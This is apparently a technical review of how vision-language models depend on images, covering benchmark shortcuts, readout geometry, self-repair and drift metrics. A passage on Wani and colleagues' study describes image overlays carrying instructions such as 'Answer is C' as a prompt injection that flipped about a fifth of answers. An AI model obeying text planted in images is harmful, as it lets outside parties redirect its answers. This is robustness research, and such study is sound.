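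A model may be able to guess the answers from the wording of the questions. In the paper's examples, the answer is "yes" for the questions that name a particular finding and "no" for one that asks about "any acute abnormality". A model that followed this pattern would do well on such questions without using the image.

The PadChest questions also come from an 861-sample collection that the paper calls a flip bank. MedGemma-4B flipped on 82% of them, about twice its rate on MIMIC-CXR, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

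MIMIC-CXR is more informative because its answers are balanced. A model that read every image correctly, and gave one fixed answer without the image, would be expected to keep 50% of its answers when the image was removed. MedGemma-4B kept 55%, and with 98 questions, chance could easily explain the difference. After LoRA on all layers it kept 81%, which is too far above 50% to be explained by chance. This suggests that the image had less influence after training, unless the model's answers with the image had become unbalanced.

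The correlation of −0.89 is less impressive than it looks, since part of it comes from the definitions. A "Dangerous" answer has to be consistent, so the "Dangerous" share can never exceed one minus the item flip rate. Suppose that in every model, exactly 70% of the stable answers stayed the same without the image. Then:

"Dangerous" share = 0.7 × (1 − item flip rate)

The correlation would be exactly −1, even though stable answers were equally likely to survive image removal in every model.

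Comparing the flip rate with the share of all answers that stay the same without the image avoids this arithmetic link and gives a correlation of −0.83. Using only the stable answers gives −0.57. Both correlations depend heavily on one result, MedGemma-4B on PadChest, and weaken to about −0.7 and −0.4 without it. A real association probably remains, but ten results from two model families are too few to establish its size. The margin could also explain some of the association, because an answer with a wide margin tends to stay the same both after rewording and without the image. The margin may be wide because the image and the text agree.

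The LLaVA-Rad results on MIMIC-CXR contradict the claim that consistency training systematically reduces image use. After training, the model's flip rate fell from 30.8% to 21.8%, and the share of its answers that stayed the same without the image fell from 79.5% to 67.9%. Consistency training can reduce flips without an obvious loss of accuracy, as *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found for MedGemma. Whether it also reduces image use seems to depend on the model.

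The remaining figure is LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% on PadChest, where the model seems to have given nearly the same answer to every question. It was right 82.6% of the time, about as often as a model that always said "yes", and *PSF-Med* leaves out its PadChest results because of a "degenerate yes-bias". On the balanced MIMIC-CXR questions, the same model flipped its answer 31% of the time.

### How much models can answer without images

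Many well-known benchmarks also contain questions that models can answer without the image. *MIRAGE* compares the accuracy of four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without images on six benchmarks. When the researchers left out the images without saying so, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses, which these percentages do not correct for. On a yes-or-no test where a model normally scores 80%, random guessing would keep 62.5% of that accuracy.

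The team also trained a small language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading VLM tested and the average radiologist. This mainly shows that the benchmark has patterns a model can learn from text. The VLMs may not have relied on the same patterns when they had the X-rays.

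Accuracy without the image also depends on whether the prompt says the image is missing. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when the prompt said so and asked for a best guess. *MIRAGE* takes this to mean that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, but the instruction might also have made it more cautious. Either way, telling the model that the image is missing can make a benchmark look more dependent on images than it is.

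*MIRAGE* proposes removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On three benchmarks this left only 23% to 26% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on one of them, MicroVQA, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right 49% of the time. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy on those questions therefore probably understates how well it reads images.

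Results from later in 2026 show that accuracy depends on the image much more for some questions than for others. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models including Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 49% to 60% without the image and 57% to 94% with it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers ten subject areas, and having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, but removing the images lowered models' accuracy by up to 60 points on some other tasks.

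High accuracy without images shows that a benchmark is a weak test of vision. But a model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one, and *MIRAGE* does not claim that models never use images.

### Omitted, blank and swapped images

The tests so far removed the image in different ways that are not interchangeable. Leaving out the image also removes its tokens from the input, so the model processes a different kind of sequence. A blank image keeps the tokens but removes the content. Another real image keeps the tokens but replaces the original content with different content.

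De Curtò and colleagues tried all three on 144 frames from their driving simulator. They also sent each original frame twice, because some models give different answers to identical inputs. The table shows how often the model chose the same action as it did for the original frame.

| Model | Same frame again | Blank image | No image | Frame from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
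| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 88% | 22% | 22% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Kimi-K3 | 21% | 23% | 17% | 21% |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose "slow" for 142 of the 144 real frames and "stop" whenever the image was blank or missing. Swapping in a frame from another scene almost never changed its action, so the action depended on whether the image showed a road and on little else. A test that used only blank or missing images would have made the model look completely dependent on the image's content. Kimi-K3's answers also changed when the image was blank, but they changed just as often when the same frame was repeated, so those changes are not evidence that it was responding to the blank image.

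SmolVLM, a small model, gave the opposite result. It chose the same action 90% of the time when the image was replaced with a blank one, but only 10% of the time when the image was removed. *Consistent but Dangerous* tests for image reliance by removing the image, so its scheme would class most of SmolVLM's answers as image-reliant, even though the content of the image hardly mattered.

Blank images have another drawback in medical tests. A blank image shows no fluid around the lungs, so a model that uses the image might well answer "no" when asked whether there is any. That answer would match the one it gave for every healthy patient, and the test would wrongly count those matches as evidence that the model ignores the image.

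Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this, but many swaps don't change the correct answer. If a share π of patients has a finding, and the tester draws both X-rays at random, the correct answer changes with probability:

2π(1 − π)

For a finding present in 10% of patients, the correct answer changes in 18% of image swaps, so a perfect reader would keep the same answer in the other 82%. The 19.6% and 30.8% that *PSF-Med* reports for the MedGemma models are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the correct answer changed.

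### Probabilities, and edits that should change the answer

Comparing probabilities reveals changes that a yes-or-no comparison misses. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the probability of answer a with the image and q(a) its probability without it, then:

KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum is over the possible answers, and the divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical. In one example from *Consistent but Dangerous*, removing the X-ray raised the probability of "yes" from 7% to 18%. The answer stayed "no", and the divergence is about 0.05. In another example, the probability rose from 7% to 79%, which changed the answer to "yes", and the divergence is about 1.2.

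By this measure, even LLaVA-Rad did not completely ignore the PadChest images. Its average divergence was 0.26, and the divergence was below 0.01 for only 0.5% of the questions. But this measure compares answers with and without an image, and the mere presence of a picture might shift the probabilities. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* avoids the problem by averaging the divergence between answers to the same question about two different real images. That average is zero only if changing the image never affects the probabilities.

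A large divergence shows that the image had an effect, but not that the effect was the right one. Testing that requires an edit that changes the image's meaning. De Curtò and colleagues mirrored their road images so that left became right. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had done well on their other tests, braking harder when the car in front was closer. It chose "left" for 50 of the original frames and should have chosen "right" for their mirror images, but it never did. Its "left" seems to have meant that the road was clear.

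Edits to single objects show a similar gap. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in an image, Lan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 94–98% with the image to 50–57% without it. From this test alone, one would conclude that the models depend heavily on the image. But when the team replaced the object in question with an unrelated one, six models still said that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene was often enough to keep the answer at "yes", so the models were using the image, but not always the part where the object would be.

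Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, measures both kinds of response, by editing captions rather than images. The nine models Lee tested don't generate answers. They give a score, s, for how well a caption c fits an image I. Lee took 40,000 photographs with human captions and made harmless rewordings, c′, such as adding "a photo of" at the start. Lee also made contradictory versions, c†, by changing one word for an object, a colour or a number, so that a cat might become a person. Each model then receives three scores:

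Invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|

Sensitivity gap = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†)

Positive rate = share of cases where s(I, c) > s(I, c†)

A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its sensitivity gap and positive rate would also be zero. EVA02-CLIP did well on both counts, with an invariance error of 0.005 and a positive rate of 90%, meaning it preferred the correct caption 90% of the time. One version of SigLIP had an invariance error of 0.055 and a positive rate of 47%. The positive rate is the fairer comparison because score ranges can differ between models. The original CLIP model was weaker on numbers than on objects, with a positive rate of 66% for changed numbers and 95% for changed objects.

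For models that answer questions, testers can use the image pairs in NaturalBench in the same way. If a model gets credit only when both answers in a pair are right, a model that gives the same answer for both images scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. A model that reads every image correctly scores 100%, whatever it would have answered without the image.

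## How can the answer stay the same while the hidden state moves?

Even when a model uses the image, its hidden state can move a long way without changing its answer. Whether the answer changes depends on the readout, the last step of processing, which turns the final hidden state into scores.

### When a movement changes the answer

A model stores one fixed vector for every token it can produce. To score a token, it multiplies that vector by the final hidden state, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. Let h be the final hidden state at the answer position, and let w_A and w_B be the stored vectors for two answers, such as "yes" and "no". If the model currently prefers A, its margin is:

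m = w_A · h − w_B · h = (w_A − w_B) · h

Now suppose that shifting the image moves the state from h to h + d. The difference between the two scores becomes m + (w_A − w_B) · d, so the model keeps answer A as long as:

(w_A − w_B) · d > −m

Only the part of d that lies along w_A − w_B affects the choice between A and B, so a movement at right angles to that difference has no effect, however long it is. The shortest movement that can make the two answers' scores equal has length m / |w_A − w_B|. If there are four options, the condition has to hold between A and each of the other three.

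In an example with a three-coordinate state, w_A = (1, 0, 0), w_B = (0, 1, 0) and h = (3, 1, 2). The scores are 3 and 1, so the model answers A with a margin of 2. The table compares two movements from this starting point. Cosine similarity, which is one minus cosine distance, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Final state | Cosine similarity to h | Straight-line distance from h | Score of A minus score of B | Same difference after normalisation | Answer |
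|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.93 | A |
| (3, 1, −4) | 0.105 | 6 | 2 | 0.68 | A |
| (1.9, 2.1, 2) | 0.910 | 1.56 | −0.2 | −0.10 | B |

Moving to (3, 1, −4) changes only the third coordinate, which neither answer uses. The new state is almost at right angles to the original, but the answer stays the same. The move to (1.9, 2.1, 2) is about a quarter as long, but it changes the answer.

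Real hidden states have much more room for movements that don't change the answer. In a state of 4,096 numbers, only about 1/64 of the length of a random movement typically lies along any given direction. Image edits don't move states at random, so this fraction is only a rough guide. But it may help explain why, in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, how far an image edit moved the last layers' activations was a weaker sign that the answer had changed.

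### Normalisation before the readout

Most language models rescale the final state before the readout. A common method divides each coordinate by the root mean square of them all. For h = (3, 1, 2), the divisor is √(14/3), or about 2.16, which reduces the margin from 2 to 0.93. Rescaling divides both scores by the same positive number, so the margin changes size but keeps its sign.

The state (3, 1, −4) is longer, so normalisation divides it by a larger number, 2.94, and its margin afterwards is only 0.68. If A and B were the only options, the probability of A would fall from 72% to 66%. Moving the state at right angles to w_A − w_B can therefore lower the model's confidence, even though it can't change the answer.

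Another common method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. This subtraction lowers both scores equally in this example but may not in a real model, which usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The subtraction and multiplication are fixed linear operations, so we can build them into w_A and w_B and use the same condition.

Some neurons in language models seem to act mainly through this rescaling. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds about a dozen directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional hidden state that have almost no direct effect on any of the 50,257 token scores. Certain neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks all the scores and the probabilities become more even without changing order. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the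 neurons' effect to the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes LayerNorm from GPT-2 models and finds that the same neurons then have almost no effect on the output.

### What the condition leaves out

The flip condition is exact only for the hidden state at the answer position after the last layer. A movement in an earlier layer passes through the later layers, which can shrink it, enlarge it or change its direction. For a very small movement, one can replace w_A − w_B with the gradient of the margin, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate. This approximation can fail for larger movements.

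Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested how quickly this straight-line approximation fails in language models. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts without changing the correct answer, then compared the hidden states for the clean and damaged prompts. When they moved a clean state a quarter of the way towards the damaged one, the gradient predicted the change in the answer's score well. When they moved it the whole way, the prediction errors were roughly four to eight times as large for prompts the model got wrong as for those it still got right. Garg and Beck attribute this gap to more strongly curved responses. Some of it may instead come from the hidden states moving further on the prompts the model got wrong, because the error of a straight-line approximation grows at least with the square of the distance.

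In the earlier layers, other tokens matter too. Garg and Beck also trained a ten-layer model on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They damaged some of the numbers, then used activation patching to restore the original internal values one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the answer position. The pretrained language models they tested showed a similar shift.

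A tester who looks only at the answer position in an early layer could therefore miss a large change in the image tokens. After the last layer, however, no change in the image tokens' states can affect the answer, because no later layer uses them.

The condition also covers only one generated token. If a model answers "yes" and then explains itself, it chooses each word of the explanation from a new hidden state, with its own scores. Each of these states draws on earlier-layer information from all the tokens before it. A difference that did not change the yes-or-no answer might still change whether the explanation calls the butterflies orange or brown.

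### Redundancy and self-repair

An answer can also survive because several parts of the model support it. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final state is a sum of contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this to divide a token's score into the direct effects of separate parts. If c_i is the output of part i, and the normalisation divisor is held fixed, the same division works for the margin, apart from a constant:

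m = Σ (w_A − w_B) · c_i

Suppose that for the original butterfly photograph, units that respond to wings contribute 1.5 to the margin for "yes", and units that respond to flowers contribute 0.5. For the shifted photograph the contributions are 0.4 and 1.6. The margin is 2 both times, although the second "yes" depends mostly on the flowers.

In that example the two changes happen to cancel. Later parts of a model can also change their output because an earlier part has changed, and make up some of the difference. Researchers call this self-repair, and most of the evidence comes from ablating attention heads in language models. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. Rushing and Nanda define:

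self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing its contribution lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. When the output of single heads in Pythia-1B and other language models was replaced with output from unrelated text, later parts of the model compensated for many heads in the later layers, but usually only in part. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the correct token's score ended up higher than before.

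Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for roughly 30% of this. Removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, so the divisor falls and all the remaining scores grow. If the correct token's score is 15 and the divisor falls by about 2%, the score gains about 0.3, enough to produce the self-repair in the example above. The rival scores grow by the same factor, so this kind of repair can restore a token's score but can't prevent the answer from flipping.

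Later parts of a model can help keep the answer the same by counteracting earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the margin falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that behave this way. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt.

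The best-studied example is a naming task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. In a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a ticket to", the next word should be "Anna", and three heads do most of the copying of that name to the output. When those heads are removed, other parts of the model make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this effect to two heads that normally lower the copied name's score.

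Other heads act as backups, and ablating one head at a time largely misses them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by importance and checks how often one of eight known backups ranks above a randomly chosen other head. This happened 60% of the time when importance was measured in the intact model, compared with 50% by chance. It happened 94% of the time when the ranking measured how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed. A head that looks unimportant in an ordinary ablation test may therefore keep the answer the same when another part fails.

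"Repair" may be a misleading word for some of this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing heads are already coupled to the main ones in the undamaged model, so removing the main heads weakens the opposition without any special response to damage. In the naming task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were opposing heads of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* had also found late layers that lower the leading token's score. It found compensation even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have explained the compensation.

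A counterweight would also reduce the effect of a small change. In the example above, if a shifted image lowers the head's contribution from 1.0 to 0.6, and the opposing neuron's output falls in proportion, from 0.7 to 0.42, the net contribution falls from 0.30 to 0.18. That is a drop of 0.12, compared with 0.4 for the head alone. But the counterweight also made the margin smaller to begin with, and the contribution falls by 40% with or without it. It is therefore unclear how much counterweights protect the answer against ordinary image changes.

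Ablation also imitates such changes poorly, since it can create combinations of internal values that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. Garg and Beck's damaged prompts are closer to the effect of editing an image. No single layer's heads were essential for recovery in their ten-layer model. Switching off half or even all of the heads in one layer left accuracy on damaged sequences close to normal, averaged over the layers they tried.

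The pretrained models recovered from some of the damage, but traces of it remained. Given the hidden states for a damaged and a clean prompt, a probe identified the damaged one 96% to 100% of the time, from the earliest layers onward. Many of the correct answers must therefore have come from states that still differed from the clean ones. Separate evidence from ablation in VLMs is needed to establish whether their vision side recovers in the same way.

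### Measuring the movement

For an original state h and a new state h′, the two usual measures of representation drift are:

Euclidean (straight-line) distance = |h − h′|

Cosine distance = 1 − (h · h′) / (|h| |h′|)

Neither measure accounts for the readout, which is why both ranked the movements in the three-coordinate example in the wrong order. They can also mislead about whether a movement was large.

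One reason is that hidden states often crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated ones point in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in three early language models. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last. Ethayarajh gives the example of a seemingly high similarity of 0.95 in a layer where two random words average 0.99. The corresponding distances are 0.05 and 0.01, so the first is five times the average distance between random words. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of random pairs in the same layer. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, use uncorrected cosine distances but compare them with distances for matched captions whose meaning has not changed.

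A few very large coordinates can produce much of this crowding. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of four language models. XLNet was the most extreme case. In its last layer, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate stayed at 180 and the other 767 reversed their signs, the cosine similarity between the old and new states would still be about 0.97.

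These coordinates did not have a matching influence on the models' output. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In XLNet and GPT-2, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity changed the predictions very little, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. They recommend standardising the states before comparing them, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

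z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardising the coordinates stops a few of them from masking changes in the rest. It also gives every coordinate equal weight, including any that the readout doesn't use, so a standardised distance doesn't measure how close the answer came to changing.

Euclidean distance is also hard to compare across models because their hidden states have different scales. If one model's states were ten times as long as another's, normalisation would remove the difference before the readout. The two models could give identical answers, yet every distance would be ten times as large in the first. Wani and colleagues report an average movement in one model as a cosine similarity of 0.866 and a Euclidean distance of 1,027. If the two states were equally long, each would have a length of about 2,000, so the distance would be about half that length. Dividing by control drift makes models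 more comparable, but they also resize images differently, so Wani and colleagues compare only the order of the effects across model families.

### Comparing whole sets of states

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of hidden states rather than two single states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to compare different networks. Let X hold the states for n original images, one per row, and let Y hold the states for the shifted versions in the same order. After subtracting each column's average, the most common version is:

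CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA measures how far images with similar states in X also have similar states in Y. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change if either whole set is rotated or uniformly rescaled. This is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, because their coordinates have no shared meaning. Within one model, however, the readout stays fixed, so the same rotation could change every answer.

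CKA can also miss a movement that all the states share. Suppose an edit adds (−1.1, 1.1, 0) to every state in the three-coordinate example. Subtracting the column averages removes this movement, so CKA remains 1 even though every A answer with a margin below 2.2 becomes a B.

CKA can also overstate how much the hidden states have changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single state far enough can bring CKA close to zero, even if all the others stay where they were. For 10,000 states spread over about 100 effective dimensions, their formula shows CKA approaching about 0.001 as a state of typical length moves farther away. They also showed that moving a whole group of states can sharply lower CKA while the same boundary still separates the groups with the same margins. Movement at right angles to the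 next layer's weights has no effect on later processing.

CKA can be high by chance too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected score for unrelated states rises with the number of coordinates, p, relative to the number of inputs, n. For random states spread equally in all directions, it is approximately:

p / (n + p)

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 images, unrelated states would score about 0.80. Real states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller. To estimate it, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the rows of one set, so that its states no longer match the inputs in the other, and recompute the score. They set a threshold τ near the top of the shuffled scores and convert an observed score s above it as follows:

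calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below τ become zero. A researcher who reports only the best match among many pairs of layers needs a further correction, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues measure how much higher by repeating the whole search on the shuffled data.

They also recommend comparing neighbours, by checking what share of each state's k nearest states are the same in both sets. For unrelated states, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of coordinates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching all the distances without changing their order can alter CKA but not neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap too would miss a movement shared by every state.

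*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a comparison in which orthogonal Procrustes generally followed changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did, though no measure was consistently best across the tests. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

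## How far do hidden states move under small changes to the image?

A hidden state can move a lot without changing the answer read out from it. Wani and colleagues measured how far ordinary image edits move hidden states in practice. Most edits moved them only a little. The one very large movement, almost as large as the distance between unrelated images, occurred in the smallest Qwen model. The measurement also mixes changes in processing with changes in wording. These data support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that models often keep their answers while their internal representations drift substantially.

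### The experiment

Wani and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma families. Their most detailed results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, which has about two billion parameters. They used questions from SeedBench, the adversarial part of POPE, and MMMU. The POPE questions are about objects that would fit the scene but may not be there. MMMU is a harder benchmark of academic questions that can involve several images. On SeedBench they ran the test four times, each with a different random set of 3,500 images, and averaged the results.

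The geometric edits (shifts, borders, crops, shrinking and rotation) are nearly the same as those of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Three other edits overlay the same box on the image. The box contains an instruction such as "Answer is C" in the semantic overlay, a meaningless string in the random overlay, and nothing in the empty overlay.

To find a model's answer, the team did not ask it to write one. They computed the log-probability of each listed option, o:

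s(o) = log P(o | image, question, options)

The option with the highest score counts as the answer. This avoids arguments about formatting, but that option may not match what the model would write without fixed options.

They then recorded five hidden states, all from the last layer of the language model:

| State | What the prompt contains | Where the state comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before an open answer | Question only | Last token before the answer |
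| Before a multiple-choice answer | Question and options, with a request to pick one | Last token before the answer |
| Open answer | Question only | Average over the answer's tokens |
| Multiple-choice answer | Question and options, with a request to pick one | Average over the answer's tokens |
| Free answer | Question and options, with a request to answer in the model's own words | Average over the answer's tokens |

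The first two seem to be states from the end of the whole prompt, although an appendix describes them as states of the last visual token. The image comes before the question in these prompts, and a token can use only what precedes it, so the last visual token would have the same state under both prompts. The measured drifts differ between the prompts, so the appendix's description can't be quite right.

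For control drift, the team measured the distances between the states for 1,000 random pairs of unrelated images. Each image seems to have kept its own question, so control pairs would differ in both picture and question, while an original image and its shifted copy share a question. Two different pictures with the same question would probably have closer states, so using such pairs as the control would make every drift look larger by comparison.

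Cohen's d measures how well the drifts separate from the control distances:

d = (mean drift − mean control drift) / s

Here s measures the spread of the two sets of distances and is the square root of the average of their variances. A d of −4 means that nearly all the drifts are far smaller than the distances between unrelated images, while a d near zero means that the two averages are close relative to s.

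### How often the answers flipped

At least one edit changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer for 37.6% of SeedBench images, and the trial flip rate was 7.9%. Rosenfeld and colleagues found similar rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Semantic overlays flipped the answer in 19.2% of trials, random overlays in 6.4% and empty overlays in 4.3%. Covering part of the picture therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect. Adding meaningless characters to the box raised the flip rate by about two points, and replacing them with a readable instruction raised it by about 13 more. Wani and colleagues describe the semantic overlay as a prompt injection, an instruction placed in the input, rather than a failure of vision.

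The instruction never named the option that the model had already chosen, so following it always meant changing the answer, which the model usually did not do. A wrong instruction changed only 10.7% of the answers that had been right. The published counts imply that about 33% of the answers that had been wrong changed, and that overlays raised accuracy by about two points while changing nearly a fifth of the answers. The accuracy gain is partly a result of the design, since an instruction that always names a different option will sometimes move the model from a wrong answer to the right one.

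The shifts, which contain no instruction, also changed answers in both directions. In an average run, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points even though 6.2% of answers changed.

### How far the states moved

The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SeedBench. Drift is measured in the free-answer state and expressed as a percentage of mean control drift. Cohen's d is calculated from cosine distances.

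| Edit | Trial flip rate | Drift by cosine distance | Drift by straight-line distance | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 4.1% | 11% | −3.88 |
| Border or crop | 6.5% | 4.6% | 12% | −3.77 |
| Shrinking | 7.9% | 4.8% | 13% | −3.50 |
| Shrinking with a margin | 8.0% | 5.7% | 16% | −3.63 |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 8.8% | 24% | −3.52 |
| Semantic overlay | 19.2% | 77.7% | 83% | −0.34 |

The geometric edits moved the hidden state by 4% to 9% of control drift in cosine distance. The straight-line percentages are higher because cosine distance grows with the square of straight-line distance when two states have equal length, which shrinks small movements relative to large ones. By either measure, the state for a shifted or rotated picture was much closer to the original's than the state for an unrelated picture was.

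The semantic overlay is the exception. It moved the state by an average cosine distance of 0.177, about 78% of the distance between unrelated images (0.228). This result provides most of the evidence for large hidden movement.

This result did not recur in Gemma-3-4B. For the same free-answer state, the overlay moved Gemma's hidden state by 0.042, about 18% of the control drift of 0.229 (Cohen's d = −6.88). Unrelated images were equally far apart in the two models, but the overlay moved Gemma's state only about a quarter as far as the other model's. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is most pronounced in their smallest model, although they report that larger models do not flip less. Across model families, overlays moved the hidden state more than geometric changes did.

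The six edits in the table rank in the same order by trial flip rate and by drift, so someone who tested only answers would have identified the same edits as the most disruptive. The flip rate is a much poorer guide to how far the hidden state moves. The semantic overlay moved the state 19 times as far as a shift did, but flipped only about three times as many answers.

The ranking can also fail in other settings. For *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) damaged 2,000 road photographs in seven ways, at five strengths each, and passed them to CLIP. CLIP scores a caption by comparing one vector for the image with one for the caption. Richards defined a hazard score, Λ, as the image's match with the best-fitting hazardous caption, such as "a cyclist in the lane", minus its match with the best-fitting safe one. A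 positive Λ counts as a hazard.

How strongly the movement of the image vector correlated with the change in Λ depended on the kind of damage. The rank correlation was 0.71 for JPEG compression but 0.27 for covering part of the picture. Motion blur flipped the most verdicts (24.2%), although it did not cause the largest movements. JPEG compression moved the vectors substantially and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Large changes in Λ occurred only when the vector had moved, but movements of the same length had very different effects.

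Under CLIP's scoring rule, as long as the same two captions remain the best fits, the change in Λ cannot exceed a constant, L, times the distance the image vector moved. Richards estimates L at 0.70 to 1.10, depending on the captions. In the plotted trials, the largest changes were only about 0.05 to 0.07 times the distance. Even the movements that produced them were therefore almost at right angles to the direction that determines the verdict, with at most about a tenth of their length along it.

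Some of this damage was severe enough to change the correct answer. For example, covering up to 60% of a photograph can hide the cyclist. So the results are better evidence about how hidden-state movement relates to decisions than about how stable CLIP is under harmless edits.

### Did the states move when the answers stayed the same?

The drift tables in *Same Answer, Different Representations* average over all trials, including those in which the answer changed, although the title refers only to trials in which it did not. Neither the main text nor the appendices report hidden-state drift separately for the two groups.

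For semantic overlays, we can work out how much this could matter. Let u be the average drift when the answer stayed the same and f the average drift when it flipped. Since 19.2% of the trials flipped:

0.177 = 0.808u + 0.192f

If the trials whose answers flipped drifted as far as unrelated images are apart (f = 0.228), then the trials whose answers stayed the same drifted by about 0.165 (u), or 72% of the control drift. For u to be zero, f would have to be about 0.92, four times the control drift. The flipped trials alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result, and the overlay probably moved many states a long way without changing the scored answer.

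The same reasoning is less reassuring for shifts. Their drift averaged 4.1% of control drift but had a standard deviation of 14.8%, so the state must have moved much farther in a minority of trials than in the rest. For example, these numbers would result if 93% of the shifts left the state unchanged and the other 7% moved it by about 58% of control drift. The real pattern is surely less extreme, but 6.2% of the shifts flipped the answer, and those trials could account for much of the average.

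The comparison by Rosenfeld and colleagues provides more direct evidence, because even edits that left the answer unchanged moved the model's activations. But it does not show changes as large as the distance between unrelated images.

Differences in wording are a bigger problem for the 78% figure. Each token of a free answer becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the model describes the original butterfly photograph as "two monarch butterflies" and the edited one as "a pair of monarchs". The scored option may be the same both times, and the model may have processed the picture in much the same way. The average state over the answer will still differ because the model processed different words. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that free-answer states include this effect.

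Comparing all five states gives some idea of its size. These are average cosine distances for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| State | Shift | Rotation | Semantic overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an open answer | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.134 |
| Before a multiple-choice answer | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Open answer | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.078 |
| Multiple-choice answer | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Free answer | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.180 |

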